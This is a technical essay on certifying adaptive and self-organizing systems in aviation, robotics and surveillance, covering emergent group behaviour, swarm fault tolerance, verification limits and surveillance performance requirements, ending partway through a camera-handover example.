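# Verifying and certifying adaptive, self-organizing AI in safety-critical systems

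## Adaptive and self-organizing systems, and what certification asks of them

An adaptive system changes its own parameters or rules in response to conditions it encounters in operation. A self-organizing system forms or changes its structure through local interactions, without a central plan. Engineers want both abilities because they can help a system keep working after part of it fails, such as when an aircraft's control surface is damaged, a surveillance network loses a sensor or a factory line loses a tool.

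The difficulty comes when a failure could hurt someone, because an authority or independent assessor must then find that the system meets the safety rules before it enters service. That judgment has depended on knowing in advance what the system will do. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) traced civil aviation certification to the single idea that engineers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation begins.

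### What counts as adaptation

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines adaptive systems by their active feedback. An adaptive system measures its actual performance, compares it with a goal, alters its parameters and measures again. It can therefore respond to events that nobody foresaw, but nobody can predict its performance without knowing its learning history. Many machines change their behaviour without adapting in this sense. An autopilot, for example, may take its gains, the numbers that set how strongly it reacts to an error, from a table indexed by airspeed and temperature. Its behaviour varies through the flight, but engineers worked out every entry in advance, and the study does not count such look-up as adaptation.

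*Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reviewed five decades of research and reported that commercial aviation had gone no further than gain scheduling, or choosing gains from a table. Jacklin blamed the certification process for this. Eight years later, Wilkinson and colleagues still found no adaptive controller of the kind they studied in any commercial aircraft, though Boeing was using adaptive control in a production guided bomb.

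### Four cases

Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which are set by training on examples. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the network as a faster replacement for a conventional algorithm, with the pilot free to ignore its advice. Its weights do not change in flight, which makes it a frozen model.

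Suppose Collins recorded a year of flights, retrained the network on the ground and shipped the result as version two. The model would then be retrained offline and reissued, but it would still not change between releases. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* allows for this practice if each new version goes through safety assurance.

Wilkinson and colleagues analyze a flight controller that adjusts its parameters during operation. It compares the aircraft's measured response with a model of how the aircraft should respond, then computes new parameter values on board. The new values take effect on a trigger, such as a pilot's command or the detection of a failure. Changing a model's parameters during operation, using operational data, is called online learning.

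In *Formal Modeling and Verification of Self-\* Systems Based on Observer/Controller-Architectures*, Nafz, Steghöfer and colleagues (2013) studied a factory cell whose machines reassign their own roles. The cell has three robots linked by two self-driving carts. Each workpiece needs a hole drilled, a screw inserted and the screw tightened, and every robot can do any of these jobs by switching tools. When a drill breaks, the cell assigns drilling to another robot, redistributes the remaining jobs and reroutes the carts to keep the work in the right order.

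A system can adapt its parameters, reorganize itself, or do both. The flight controller adjusts its parameters within a fixed structure, while the cell reassigns tasks among its robots without changing their drilling programs. In a cell that did both, a robot might adjust its drilling pressure as the bit wore down, then hand the job to a neighbour if the bit snapped.

Neither adaptation nor self-organization needs machine learning. Nafz and colleagues built two versions of the cell's reorganizing layer, and neither used a trained model. In one, a central constraint solver searched for an assignment of tools that satisfied a list of stated conditions. In the other, the robots formed coalitions and looked for the smallest group able to repair the cell. Strictly, only the coalition version is self-organizing, because the solver is a central planner.

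### The vocabulary of approval

Verification means showing that a system meets its written requirements, and validation means showing that those requirements are right for the intended use. If the cruise adviser is required never to recommend an altitude above the aircraft's ceiling, a tester verifies this by checking its recommendations. Validation includes deciding whether the requirements should also cover turbulence, which testing against the existing requirements cannot settle.

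Certification is the formal finding that a system meets the applicable rules. *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (Cofer, 2012) defines it for aviation as legal recognition by the regulator, and distinguishes the finding that a design is adequately safe from the finding that each product conforms to that design. The distinction matters for adaptive systems because a product can conform to the certified design when it leaves the factory and later change so that it no longer does.

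A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It differs in emphasis from following a standard, where the applicant meets objectives that a committee agreed in advance. In *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby (2009) thought that standards were effective in conservative fields, where they record the lessons of earlier systems, but were likely to be less effective where innovation moves faster than experience. A developer may well use compliance with a standard as part of the evidence in a safety case.

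Every such argument holds only under certain conditions. A component's operational design domain states the conditions in which it is meant to work. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes this domain from the broader operational domain of the whole system, and expects it to be more detailed. Listing a separate range for each condition may not be enough, because some conditions depend on others. For example, a cruise adviser might have to cover high altitudes only at low aircraft weights. The domain also determines which data developers collect for training and what they monitor in service. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, offers a tabular language for specifying these domains, on the grounds that EASA gives developers no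 further guidance on how to do so.

### The conventional process

Approval of a conventional system starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers ask how each function could fail and what would follow. In aviation, they grade the consequence on a scale from no safety effect to catastrophic. The grade sets the assurance level, which determines how much evidence the component needs.

Requirements come next, and they are set in layers. Aircraft requirements lead to system requirements, which lead to requirements on individual items of software and hardware. At each step, the designer has to explain how the lower layer satisfies the one above. Wilkinson and colleagues add that, under the aviation guidelines, a requirement is valid only if there is some means of verifying it, which would rule out a requirement such as "The controller shall adapt well."

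Designers then write code to meet the lowest layer of requirements, and testers check the item, then the system, then the whole aircraft. Each test traces to a requirement and has an expected result written before the test runs. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise, because code that no requirement-based test reaches may do something the requirements don't call for.

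The authority approves one specific configuration of code, parameter values and hardware. For any later modification, the developer starts with an impact analysis to identify which parts of the original safety assessment the change affects. The developer then repeats the verification for those parts and confirms or corrects the analysis. Aviation authorities classify modifications as minor or major.

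The sequence is much the same elsewhere, though the details differ. Under European air traffic rules, for instance, the "system" includes procedures and people as well as equipment, and the air traffic service provider assesses the safety of each change to it. Industrial control has its own standard, IEC 61508. The sequence depends on four assumptions: engineers can specify behaviour completely, they can trace each piece of the design to a requirement, repeating a test gives the same result, and the configuration does not change.

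### Where each case breaks the process

A frozen model keeps its configuration and gives repeatable tests on the same platform, but developers cannot trace requirements through it. They can state what the network as a whole must achieve but cannot derive its thousands of weights from that statement or say which requirement a given weight serves. The FAA calls the links between requirements and weights "broken". EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation directors, was milder, saying that learned behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully" by passing requirements down. Coverage also fails because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage and reveal almost nothing.

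How hard it is to write a complete specification depends on the task. The cruise adviser replaced an existing algorithm, which can presumably supply a reference answer for any input. No such reference exists for a network that must recognise a runway in fog, so the training images have to serve as much of the specification.

Retraining inherits these problems and also strains the assumption that the configuration is fixed. The assumption still holds within each release, because the version does not change while someone assesses it. However, test results do not automatically carry over to the next version, because retraining can change any of the weights, and it is hard to show through an impact analysis that the effect is confined to one part of the network. The FAA notes that, in practice, a developer can therefore update no faster than it can assure the updates.

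With a controller that adapts in flight, repeatable tests and the fixed configuration both go. A toy version shows how. Let *r* be the pilot's command and let the controller send *θr* to the control surface, where *θ* is an adjustable gain. The aircraft responds with *y* = *bθr*, where *b* measures how effective the surface is. The goal is *y* = *r*, so after each command the controller applies the rule

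*θ*(new) = *θ* + *γr*(*r* − *y*),

in which *γ* is a fixed step size. On a healthy aircraft *b* is 1 and, with suitable commands, *θ* settles at 1. If damage halves *b*, then *θ* climbs towards 2, and the same command now sends the surface a signal twice as large as the one on the test record. The code has not changed by a single character.

Traceability is still possible in this example because an engineer can justify every term of the rule. But Wilkinson and colleagues found it infeasible to show, by review, test or conventional analysis, that the system meets all its requirements for every value its parameters might take. Real-valued parameters have infinitely many possible values even within a narrow range. It is also hard to specify an expected test result when the controller's exact state was learned and the tester cannot observe it. The FAA concludes that nobody can qualify each version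 of a system that keeps learning in service, so the assurance has to address the learning itself.

A group of robots that reassigns its own roles also has no fixed configuration, because the arrangement of the robots can change even when each robot's software is conventional, fully traced and unchanged since approval. The requirement "insert the screw" no longer belongs to a particular robot, so a hazard analysis that named robot 2 as the inserter goes out of date when robot 2's tool breaks and another robot takes over.

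Whether a system can be specified completely depends on its size and on whether new machines can join. Three robots sharing three jobs, one each, allow six assignments, and a tester could try them all. Ten robots and ten jobs allow 3,628,800, not counting cart routes or the steps from one assignment to another. Nafz and colleagues observe that if new machines may join later, designers cannot build a comprehensive model at all. Tests are also harder to repeat, because the order in which messages arrive can affect the outcome. Tests of single robots can miss emergent behaviour, which arises only from interactions between robots.

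The cell stops work while it reorganizes. Nafz and colleagues also studied virtual power plants, in which software schedules many small generators and revises the schedule as forecasts change. These generators keep running on the old schedule while they wait for a new one, so an assessor finds no clear boundary between normal operation and adaptation.

### Three properties that people confuse

Writing on AI certification often uses "adaptive", "non-deterministic" and "black box" as if they meant nearly the same thing. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), for example, contrasts standards that assume deterministic behaviour with AI that shows "adaptive and non-deterministic characteristics". The frozen cruise adviser need not be either adaptive or non-deterministic.

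Non-determinism means that the same starting state and inputs can lead to different results. Even without AI, a multithreaded program can give different outputs on different runs, because its threads access shared memory in an order that can vary. Conventionally, engineers design such programs so that the variation does not affect anything important. Wilkinson and colleagues found the term so ambiguous that they dropped it from most of their study and asked instead whether engineers could understand, predict and verify the effect of the adaptation.

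A system is opaque when people cannot see why it gives a particular output. A frozen neural network can be deterministic, always returning the same answer to the same input, and still be opaque because people cannot interpret its weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that the outputs of such models are neither random nor unpredictable. The models' logic comes from correlations in data rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

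Adaptation changes the system itself, and the rule governing that change can be fully known. The toy controller has one rule and no random element. Each update multiplies the gap between the gain *θ* and its ideal value, 1/*b*, by 1 − *γbr*². With *γ* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, commands of size 1 halve the gap each time, and the controller settles. Commands of size 3 multiply it by −3.5, so the gain swings from side to side ever more widely. Even with the rule known, nobody can predict the gain after an hour's flying without knowing the commands and the state of the aircraft throughout that hour.

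The remedies therefore differ. Removing randomness from a network does not make its weights easier to interpret, and even an excellent explanation of its current parameters may not hold once they change.

### The order of work

Wilkinson and colleagues advise applicants to begin with a safety assessment that produces a safety case, derive safety requirements from it through system design, and only then address software assurance. For a system that may also reorganize itself, engineers first identify what the parts could do together that none could do alone. They then determine what must stay predictable in the intended use and how much adaptation current rules allow. EASA's 2024 guidance, for example, covers models frozen at approval but not online learning.

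The next step is to prove that an adaptive controller stays stable, that a reorganizing group stays within set limits, and that mathematical models of the group's behaviour show no unsafe state. Testing and simulation check the assumptions behind these proofs. In service, a simpler, fully verified mechanism guards the adaptive component, and each later change must go through a process that keeps the safety case valid.

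## How interacting parts produce behaviour that tests of single parts miss

Emergent behaviour comes from interactions between parts, so every robot in a group can pass its own tests while the group fails. Emergent behaviour can be useful or dangerous, and engineers can sometimes calculate it in advance.

### What makes behaviour emergent

A safety assessment can treat a behaviour as emergent if explaining it requires a concept that applies to none of the parts in isolation. This is stricter than the common practice of calling a behaviour emergent because it was surprising, which is a poor criterion for safety assessment because engineers differ in what surprises them. Deadlock, in which two programs each wait for the other, is emergent because a program running alone has no other to wait for. The total weight of a swarm is not emergent, because it is only a sum of weights.

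On this definition, a behaviour can be emergent even if engineers understand it or designed it. Networked computers, for example, can keep a common time by exchanging clock readings, calculating a shared value and correcting every clock towards it. A single clock cannot tolerate its own failure, but a group of at least 3*k* + 1 clocks can tolerate *k* faulty ones, so four clocks can tolerate one faulty clock.

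Engineers who combine independent systems into larger ones ask whether the designers expected an emergent behaviour and whether it is beneficial or harmful. Expected benefits are usually the reason for combining the systems, and designers can guard against expected harm. Unexpected harm is the most difficult for certification because the requirements don't cover it, so tests based on them don't check for it.

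Such behaviour is harder to find when it can't be predicted without simulating the system. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, called a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules governing the parts and the outside conditions, "but only by simulation". His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, spreads in all directions and throws off smaller patterns that glide away. The rules determine whether it will grow forever, but the only known way to find out is to run them. It stops growing after 1,103 steps. Bedau argued that even an unlimited calculator would have to go through the steps, so the need to simulate does not come from human limits.

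Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* replies that emergent large-scale states must both require a simulation to predict and be compressible, meaning that some description of them is shorter than a list of what every part is doing. This would exclude patternless noise, however much computing it took to predict. The added condition matters more to philosophers than to safety assessors, who must consider a harmful state whether or not it has a short description.

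Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa (2016), in *Emergent Behaviour*, applied a later version of Bedau's scheme to air traffic. The scheme calls group properties "resultant" if a formula can predict them without simulation. Collision risk on parallel ocean routes is resultant because analysts can calculate it from the route layout, the traffic flow and the statistics of large deviations from course. At the other extreme, "strong" emergence covers properties that not even a simulation could derive. Blom and colleagues give an airline's safety culture as an example, though Bedau had found the idea of strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic".

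One risk that showed only in simulation involved a proposed runway operation. Aircraft would often taxi across a runway that others were using for take-off, and an alerting system would warn the controller of conflicts. Analysts using fault trees and event trees, which break an accident down into combinations of separate events, concluded that the alerting system would reduce risk significantly. Analysts then simulated the pilots, controllers and equipment together many times, with random variation in how each performed, and found that the reduction was small. In most cases where the alert gave the controller time to warn a pilot, one of the pilots had already seen the conflict and begun to resolve it. When the pilots had missed it, the warning often came too late to help. An alerting system could therefore meet all its own requirements and still add little safety.

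### Nineteen units and twenty-one

A small example can be worked out in full. Suppose that *n* identical units each hold a number, such as a speed, and have to agree on it. At every step, each unit adds up its differences from all the others and moves by 0.1 of the sum. For unit *i*,

*x*ᵢ(new) = *x*ᵢ + 0.1 × [(*x*₁ − *x*ᵢ) + (*x*₂ − *x*ᵢ) + … + (*x*ₙ − *x*ᵢ)].

If *T* is the total of all the values, the bracket equals *T* − *nx*ᵢ. The new value is therefore (1 − 0.1*n*)*x*ᵢ + 0.1*T*. Subtracting the same expression for another unit *k* removes *T* and leaves

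*x*ᵢ(new) − *x*ₖ(new) = (1 − 0.1*n*)(*x*ᵢ − *x*ₖ).

So every difference in the group changes by the factor 1 − 0.1*n* at each step. With five units the factor is 0.5, and the differences halve. With ten it is 0, and the differences disappear in one step. With 19 it is −0.9, so each unit overshoots and the differences change sign at every step, but they still shrink to about a third of their original size after ten steps. With 21 the factor is −1.1, and a difference of 1 metre per second would grow to 2.6 after ten steps and to 117 after fifty if the motors allowed it.

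None of the 21 units has changed, and each would follow its specification exactly on a test bench. Two units tested together would converge smoothly, with a factor of 0.8. The fault occurs because too many corrections arrive at once. In Blom and colleagues' terms, the behaviour is resultant, because a line of algebra gives the limit (fewer than 20 units) without simulation. A designer can then write that limit into the conditions of use.

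The designer could also let each unit respond only to its two neighbours in a ring. With this rule, the group would stay stable at any size, although large rings would take longer to agree. Tegling, Bamieh and Sandberg (2022), in *Scale Fragilities in Localized Consensus Dynamics*, proved that local communication can also make groups unsafe to enlarge. In their model, a command changes a unit's value through a chain of accumulations, as a car's acceleration builds up into speed and its speed into distance. The group becomes unstable beyond some finite size if the chain has three or more stages, the units respond only to differences from a bounded number of nearby neighbours, and the gains stay fixed as the group grows.

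For a three-stage chain in a two-way ring, with every gain set to 1, the stability criterion allows at most five units, and seven will diverge. In a large ring, a disagreement can spread so gradually around the circle that each unit differs very little from its neighbours, and the correction is then too weak for the lag in the chain. This is almost the opposite of the problem with 21 units, where the total correction was too strong.

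A two-stage model is closer to an ordinary vehicle, and it loses stability in the same way in certain one-way networks, including rings in which each unit tracks only the one ahead. Tegling and colleagues warn that vehicles using adaptive cruise control in a ring are at risk, though this result comes from a mathematical model, not from measurements of cars on a road. They also show that a leaderless ring can stay stable if each unit's neighbourhood grows in proportion to *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the size of the group. If the group follows a leader, neighbourhoods have to grow in proportion to *N*, so communication is no longer local.

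### Delay, thresholds, learning and history

**Delay.** Return to the group in which every unit listens to every other, and suppose that readings arrive one step late. The difference *d* between two units now follows

*d*(next) = *d*(now) − 0.1*n* × *d*(previous).

Without the delay, ten units agreed at once. With a delay of one step, if they start with a difference of 1 for two steps, the difference goes through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. The swings die out with nine units and grow with eleven, so one step of delay has halved the safe group size. Lines of vehicles can oscillate in a related way, which control engineers call string instability. Each driver or controller reacts late to the vehicle in front, so light braking at the front becomes harder braking further down the line.

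Delay can also make a system fail without any oscillation. In the *Proceedings of the 2008 Workshop on Complex Systems Modelling and Simulation*, Paunovski, Eleftherakis and Cowling cite a fairly simple business application in which a small rise in a database server's response time led to complete loss of service. Industrial alarm networks can fail in a similar way, which testing one alarm at a time would not reveal. One serious fault sets off a burst of alarm messages, which slows the network. Senders that receive no acknowledgement in time resend their messages, which slows the network further.

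A group's behaviour can also change abruptly when its density or connectivity passes a critical point. On a busy road, a relatively small increase in demand can cause a sudden drop in speed, so the road carries fewer vehicles just when more drivers want to use it. Blom and colleagues note that air traffic largely avoids this transition because managers cap the flow of aircraft.

In a network, the critical quantity may be how many further failures each failure causes. Suppose that each power line that trips causes an average of 0.5 more lines to trip. One initial fault will then take out an average of two lines in total. If the figure is 0.9, the total rises to ten, and at 1 only the size of the grid limits the damage. SEBoK's *Emergence*, an entry in an online guide to systems engineering, cites the 2003 US–Canada blackout as a case of cascading shutdown caused by the design of the system,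 with no equipment failure. In fact, power lines and a control-room alarm system did fail early on, but those local faults do not explain why the blackout covered such a large area.

Two drone operators each use a planner that learns which of two flight corridors was quieter yesterday and sends today's fleet there. Tested alone against recorded traffic, either planner finds the quiet corridor and stays in it. When both enter service in the northern corridor, they crowd it, so both move south the next day and back north the day after. Neither planner has a bug. The tests missed this behaviour because recorded traffic doesn't respond to a planner's choices, whereas in service each planner responds to the other's.

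Good records of this happening in safety-critical service are hard to find, partly because so few such systems are allowed to learn in service. The nearest familiar case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. Trading programs were responding to price movements that other programs' orders had helped to cause. The crash is evidence of this feedback, but the feedback can occur without learning, so the crash doesn't show what further problems learning would add. In air traffic, pilots and controllers already adapt to one another and to their equipment, so a new automated tool will change what they do, as the runway study found.

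The same set of parts can succeed or fail depending on the order of past events. Suppose one booking program locks the payment record and then the seat, while another locks the seat and then the payment record. If either finishes before the other starts, both succeed. If each takes its first lock before either has taken its second, they deadlock: each waits forever for the lock the other holds. Operators of early computers that ran several programs at once saw occasional unexplained halts of this kind, which were fully explained only around 1970. Tiny differences in timing decide which program gets a lock first. Robots that share tools can deadlock in the same way, and they may pass a thousand test runs only because the order of events that causes deadlock never occurred.

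### Partly failed robots

Robots that had only partly failed caused problems in two studies of swarm reliability by Alan Winfield and colleagues in Bristol. Self-organizing groups have a reputation for surviving the loss of members, and the studies tested the idea that larger swarms should be more reliable because they have no leader to lose and plenty of spares.

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, analysed faults in a robot swarm on paper, using failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and works out what each failure would do to the whole. The swarm moves towards a beacon and surrounds it, and its members stay together by radio. Each robot broadcasts its identity and those of its neighbours, and turns back when it starts to lose contact with the group. Winfield and Nembrini assessed how six kinds of robot fault would affect each of five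 swarm behaviours, assuming that under 5 per cent of the robots had the fault. Of the 30 combinations, they judged that 15 would have no effect, nine would have minor effects and six would be serious.

All six serious combinations involved a robot that could no longer travel but could still communicate. Its neighbours still treat it as part of the swarm and turn back rather than leave it, so it holds the swarm in place. A robot that loses all power does much less harm because it stops communicating, and the others steer around it as an obstacle.

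Winfield and Nembrini then built a simple reliability model. If *p*₁ is the chance that a robot's motors fail while the rest of it works, and *p*₆ the chance that it fails completely, the reliability of a swarm of *N* robots is

*R* = (1 − *p*₁)^*N* − *p*₆^*N*.

In this model, the swarm works if no robot has become an anchor and at least one is still running. With *p*₁ = 0.001 and *p*₆ = 0.1, three robots give a reliability of 0.996, and four give almost the same. A hundred robots give only 0.905, because any of the hundred could become an anchor. The model is crude because it treats a single anchor as fatal, although simulations suggested that a swarm can sometimes pull free, and because it ignores the minimum number of robots the task needs. Winfield and Nembrini attached a "clear health warning" to the result but still judged swarms robust overall.

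Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, then induced the failures in real machines. They used ten e-pucks, which are small wheeled laboratory robots, and a different rule for moving towards a beacon. Each robot can tell whether the beacon's infrared light reaches it but not where the light comes from. Robots in the light keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this small difference makes the whole group drift towards the beacon. The drift is emergent, since it took at least five robots to produce it.

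The experimenters disabled one or two robots and timed how long the rest took to move past them, repeating each condition ten times. The baseline is the time the swarm would need to pass a robot that did not slow it.

| Induced failure | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Baseline, no delay | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors, still signalling | 879 s |
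| Two robots with dead motors, still signalling | 1,279 s, and the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs |

One completely failed robot added about a minute to a run, which is well within the spread between runs, but one partly failed robot added more than nine minutes. In some runs, healthy robots also stayed behind because the partly failed robot's signals still attracted them.

Bjerknes and Winfield estimated the reliability of larger swarms by combining these times with a model in which the swarm needs at least *k* working robots out of *N*. A bigger swarm is wider and moves more slowly, so the time it takes to get clear of a broken robot grows in proportion to its size, at 87.9 seconds per robot. They assumed that the swarm could tolerate failures in 10 per cent of its members and that a robot runs for eight hours on average before failing. A swarm of 40 would then need 59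 minutes to get clear. In that time each robot has about an 11.5 per cent chance of failing, so on average 4.6 robots fail, but the swarm can tolerate only four. The modelled reliability is 0.5, compared with about 0.9 for a swarm of 20. If robots ran for 24 hours on average before failing, a swarm of 70 could achieve 0.9.

The times for ten robots are measurements, but the figures for larger swarms are extrapolations. They are based on the assumptions that the 10 per cent tolerance for ten robots also holds for a hundred, and that every failure is of the worst kind. The exact numbers could easily be wrong. The argument behind them is harder to dispute, because adding robots adds both spares and potential anchors, and in this swarm it also lengthens every recovery.

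The remedy, which Bjerknes and Winfield compared to an immune system, is for robots to detect and isolate faulty neighbours. Detection is the hard part because a robot with dead motors still sends normal signals. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), a paper on robot swarms, also treats it as established that partly failed robots can significantly degrade a swarm and that fault tolerance needs active measures as well as redundancy.

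### Verifying a group of any size

Since so much depends on the size of the group, an assessor would like a proof that covers every size. *Limits for Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986) showed that checking a design for every group size is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give a correct yes or no for every possible design. *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder, 2024) explains that this holds even when each unit has only a finite number of states.

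Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, describe how proofs of this kind usually work. They start from a two-counter machine, a program that can add 1 to either of two counters, subtract 1, and check whether a counter is at zero. Such a machine can in principle compute anything that a computer can, and no algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it will ever stop. The proof uses a group of *n* + 1 units to simulate *n* steps of the machine. One unit acts as the controller, and the other *n* jointly store the counters. The controller enters an alarm state if the machine stops, so groups of every size are free of alarms exactly when the machine runs forever. A method that could verify every group at every size would therefore also determine whether each such machine stops, which no algorithm can do.

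The theorem rules out a universal method, but proofs about particular swarms are still possible. The limit of fewer than 20 units in the earlier example, for instance, was proved for groups of every size. The theorem also does not apply if the designer fixes a maximum number of finite-state units, because a checker can then in principle examine every combination of states. However, the number of combinations, like the number of job assignments in the factory cell, grows very quickly with the size of the group.

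Designers can also restrict how the units communicate. Guillou and colleagues point out that Apt and Kozen's proof depends on units having identities and on the structure of their communication. If identical units pass a single blank token around a ring, a broad class of properties can be verified again, and for some designs checking a few small groups covers all larger ones. But Bloem and colleagues report that the problem is undecidable once the token can carry a value, even in a one-way ring. When every unit can broadcast to every other, an algorithm can decide whether the system can ever reach a forbidden state, but not, in general, whether a desired state keeps recurring. If broadcasts reach only nearby units and chains of units can grow without limit, as they might in a drone network that relays messages, even whether the system can reach a forbidden state is generally undecidable.

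A decidable problem can still take too long to solve in practice. For groups that broadcast to all members, the worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Guillou and colleagues studied protocols in which no unit is ever in a state where it could both send and receive. Under this restriction, checking whether any unit can reach a given bad state takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the protocol's size.

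A designer can use such a result only by building the real machines to obey its restriction. Winfield and Nembrini's robots broadcast their own identities and those of their neighbours, and they pass messages only within radio range. Both features help the swarm stay together, but either one excludes it from the simplest designs for which a general method exists.

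## What must be predictable in surveillance, air traffic and industrial systems

People who depend on surveillance, air traffic and industrial systems need to know how far off a radar's position for an aircraft can be, or how late a robot can drill a hole. They don't need to know in advance exactly where the aircraft will appear on the screen or which robot will drill the next hole. An engineer can test for predictability once a requirement states it as a limit on how often a function fails, how long it takes to respond or how large its error grows. A requirement can also list the outputs a system may produce and forbid all others.

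Limits of this kind suit systems that change. After damage, the toy flight controller's gain climbed from 1 towards 2, so the controller would fail any requirement that fixed its gain. It could still meet a requirement that the aircraft's response stay within 5 per cent of the pilot's command from three seconds after the damage.

### Aircraft surveillance

EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management, has set limits for the equipment that shows controllers where aircraft are. The limits apply to cooperative surveillance, in which each aircraft carries equipment that reports its identity and altitude. They depend on how far apart controllers must keep the aircraft, typically 5 nautical miles (NM; 9.3 km) en route and 3 NM near airports.

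| Mandatory limit (recommended limit in brackets) | 5 NM separation | 3 NM separation |
|---|---|---|
| Update interval | 8 s (6 s) | 5 s (4 s) |
| Probability of a position update in each interval, for every flight | at least 97% | at least 97% |
| Position error, all flights together | 500 m (350 m) | 300 m (210 m) |
| Position error, any one flight | 550 m (385 m) | 330 m (230 m) |

The position errors are root mean squares. An assessor squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, so one error of 1,000 m counts as much as four of 500 m.

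The required update intervals and error limits are based more on history than on theory. ICAO's *Guidance Material on Reporting Probability of ADS-B Update* (2008) explains that radars turn at a fixed rate and that controllers usually see new data at about the same rate, roughly every five seconds near airports. According to Alford, in *EUROCONTROL Specification for ATM Surveillance System Performance*, a briefing from New Zealand's air traffic provider, EUROCONTROL copied its intervals from an older radar standard and kept them for newer technologies. The mandatory error limit works out at 100 m for each nautical mile of separation. Groskreutz and Muñoz Dominguez (2015), in *Required Surveillance Performance for reduced minimal-pair arrival separations*, applied the same ratio to a proposed 2 NM spacing between arriving aircraft and got 200 m. They called the result rough and then checked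 it with a model.

The assessor's counting method matters as much as the limit. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Technical Specifications for PJ.14-W2-84f TRL6 Surveillance Performance Monitoring* (2022) describes software that divides each flight's path into update intervals and calculates the percentage that contain a correct report. For a flight of fewer than 100 intervals, the software instead deducts one percentage point for each miss. Without that rule, a flight with 20 intervals and one miss would score 95 per cent and fail.

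An hour's flight has 450 intervals of eight seconds, and the 97 per cent limit allows 13 of them to pass without a new position. Those misses would hardly matter if they were scattered through the hour, but 13 in a row would leave the controller without a new position for more than 100 seconds, in which an airliner at 450 knots covers 13 NM. EUROCONTROL therefore has a separate measure for gaps longer than three intervals. It also measures runs of at least three position errors in the same direction, each above 926 m under the 5 NM rules. Such a run can shift the whole track sideways, whereas scattered errors leave its general line visible. Alford warns that this shift may invalidate the controller's predictions.

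Delay also causes position error, because the software compares the reported position with where the aircraft was at the moment of display. At 450 knots, an uncorrected delay of two seconds adds about 460 m, nearly the whole allowance.

Under the 5 NM rules, the software classes a report more than 2,100 m from the aircraft as a false target and leaves it out of the average error. A tracker's average could therefore improve if its largest errors grew beyond 2,100 m, so an applicant who presents only the average error has given little evidence of performance. Other measures do reflect these errors, because the interval counts as missed and the report adds to the density of false targets.

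Assessing a tracker on ordinary traffic requires at least 36,000 intervals, or 80 flight hours at eight seconds each, and the provider must repeat the assessment after any modification that may affect performance. With 100 aircraft in the airspace, collecting the data takes 48 minutes. An adaptive tracker that retuned itself every few minutes would change many times before the assessment was finished.

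Under the UK CAA's *Surveillance data performance requirements*, providers must set their own requirements for the accuracy, availability, integrity, continuity and timeliness of surveillance data, and verify that they meet them. Showing that an operation is safe takes a separate local assessment, even if the operation meets EUROCONTROL's figures. Those figures may change, as EUROCONTROL's *Consultation* (2026) invited comments on a proposed new edition until 26 August 2026.

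### Security sensing

Intruders are harder to track than aircraft because they do not report their presence. Site surveillance also has no general equivalent of the 5 NM minimum, so the operator has to work out the limits for each site. For example, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover the 600 m between a fence and a fuel store in 30 seconds. If the guards need 20 seconds to act, the sensors have 10 seconds to detect the drone, confirm it and raise the alarm.

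A test of such a system needs several measures. *Designing an Objective-Driven Test Method for the Comparative Performance Evaluation* (2024), which deals with commercial counter-drone systems, defines accuracy as the distance between an object and the tracks that represent it. Accuracy is undefined if no track represents the object, so a system that missed a drone would get no accuracy score for it rather than a bad one. The method also measures the longest time that any one track follows an object, as a share of the time the object was present.

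Averages across targets can mislead too. In *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026), a simulated network tracked three drones over ten runs and detected them 84, 73 and 54 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent average obscures the low detection rate for the third drone, which matters if that drone is the one carrying a payload. The evaluation combines position error, missed targets and false targets into one score, which can be split back into those three parts to show which went wrong.

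### How a camera network passes on a track

A guard who follows someone across a bank of screens chooses the next camera by eye. Esterle, Lewis and colleagues, in *Socio-Economic Vision Graph Generation and Handover in Distributed Smart Camera Networks*, had the cameras settle it among themselves in a market. Each camera runs a program that tries to maximise a score, which rises with how clearly the camera sees the objects it is tracking and how confidently it recognises them. The cameras start without a map of which views adjoin. A handover goes like this:

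1. Camera A is responsible for tracking a person. It announces an auction and sends out a description of the person's appearance, either at regular intervals or only when the person is about to leave its view.
2. Each camera that receives the announcement looks for the person. If it finds them, it works out what the track would add to its score and bids that amount.
3. If the best bid beats A's own valuation, the highest bidder takes over the track and pays A the second-highest price.
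4. A strengthens its record of a link with the winner. Links fade when no trades renew them, much as an ant trail evaporates.
5. A uses the strengths of its links to decide which cameras to invite to later auctions.

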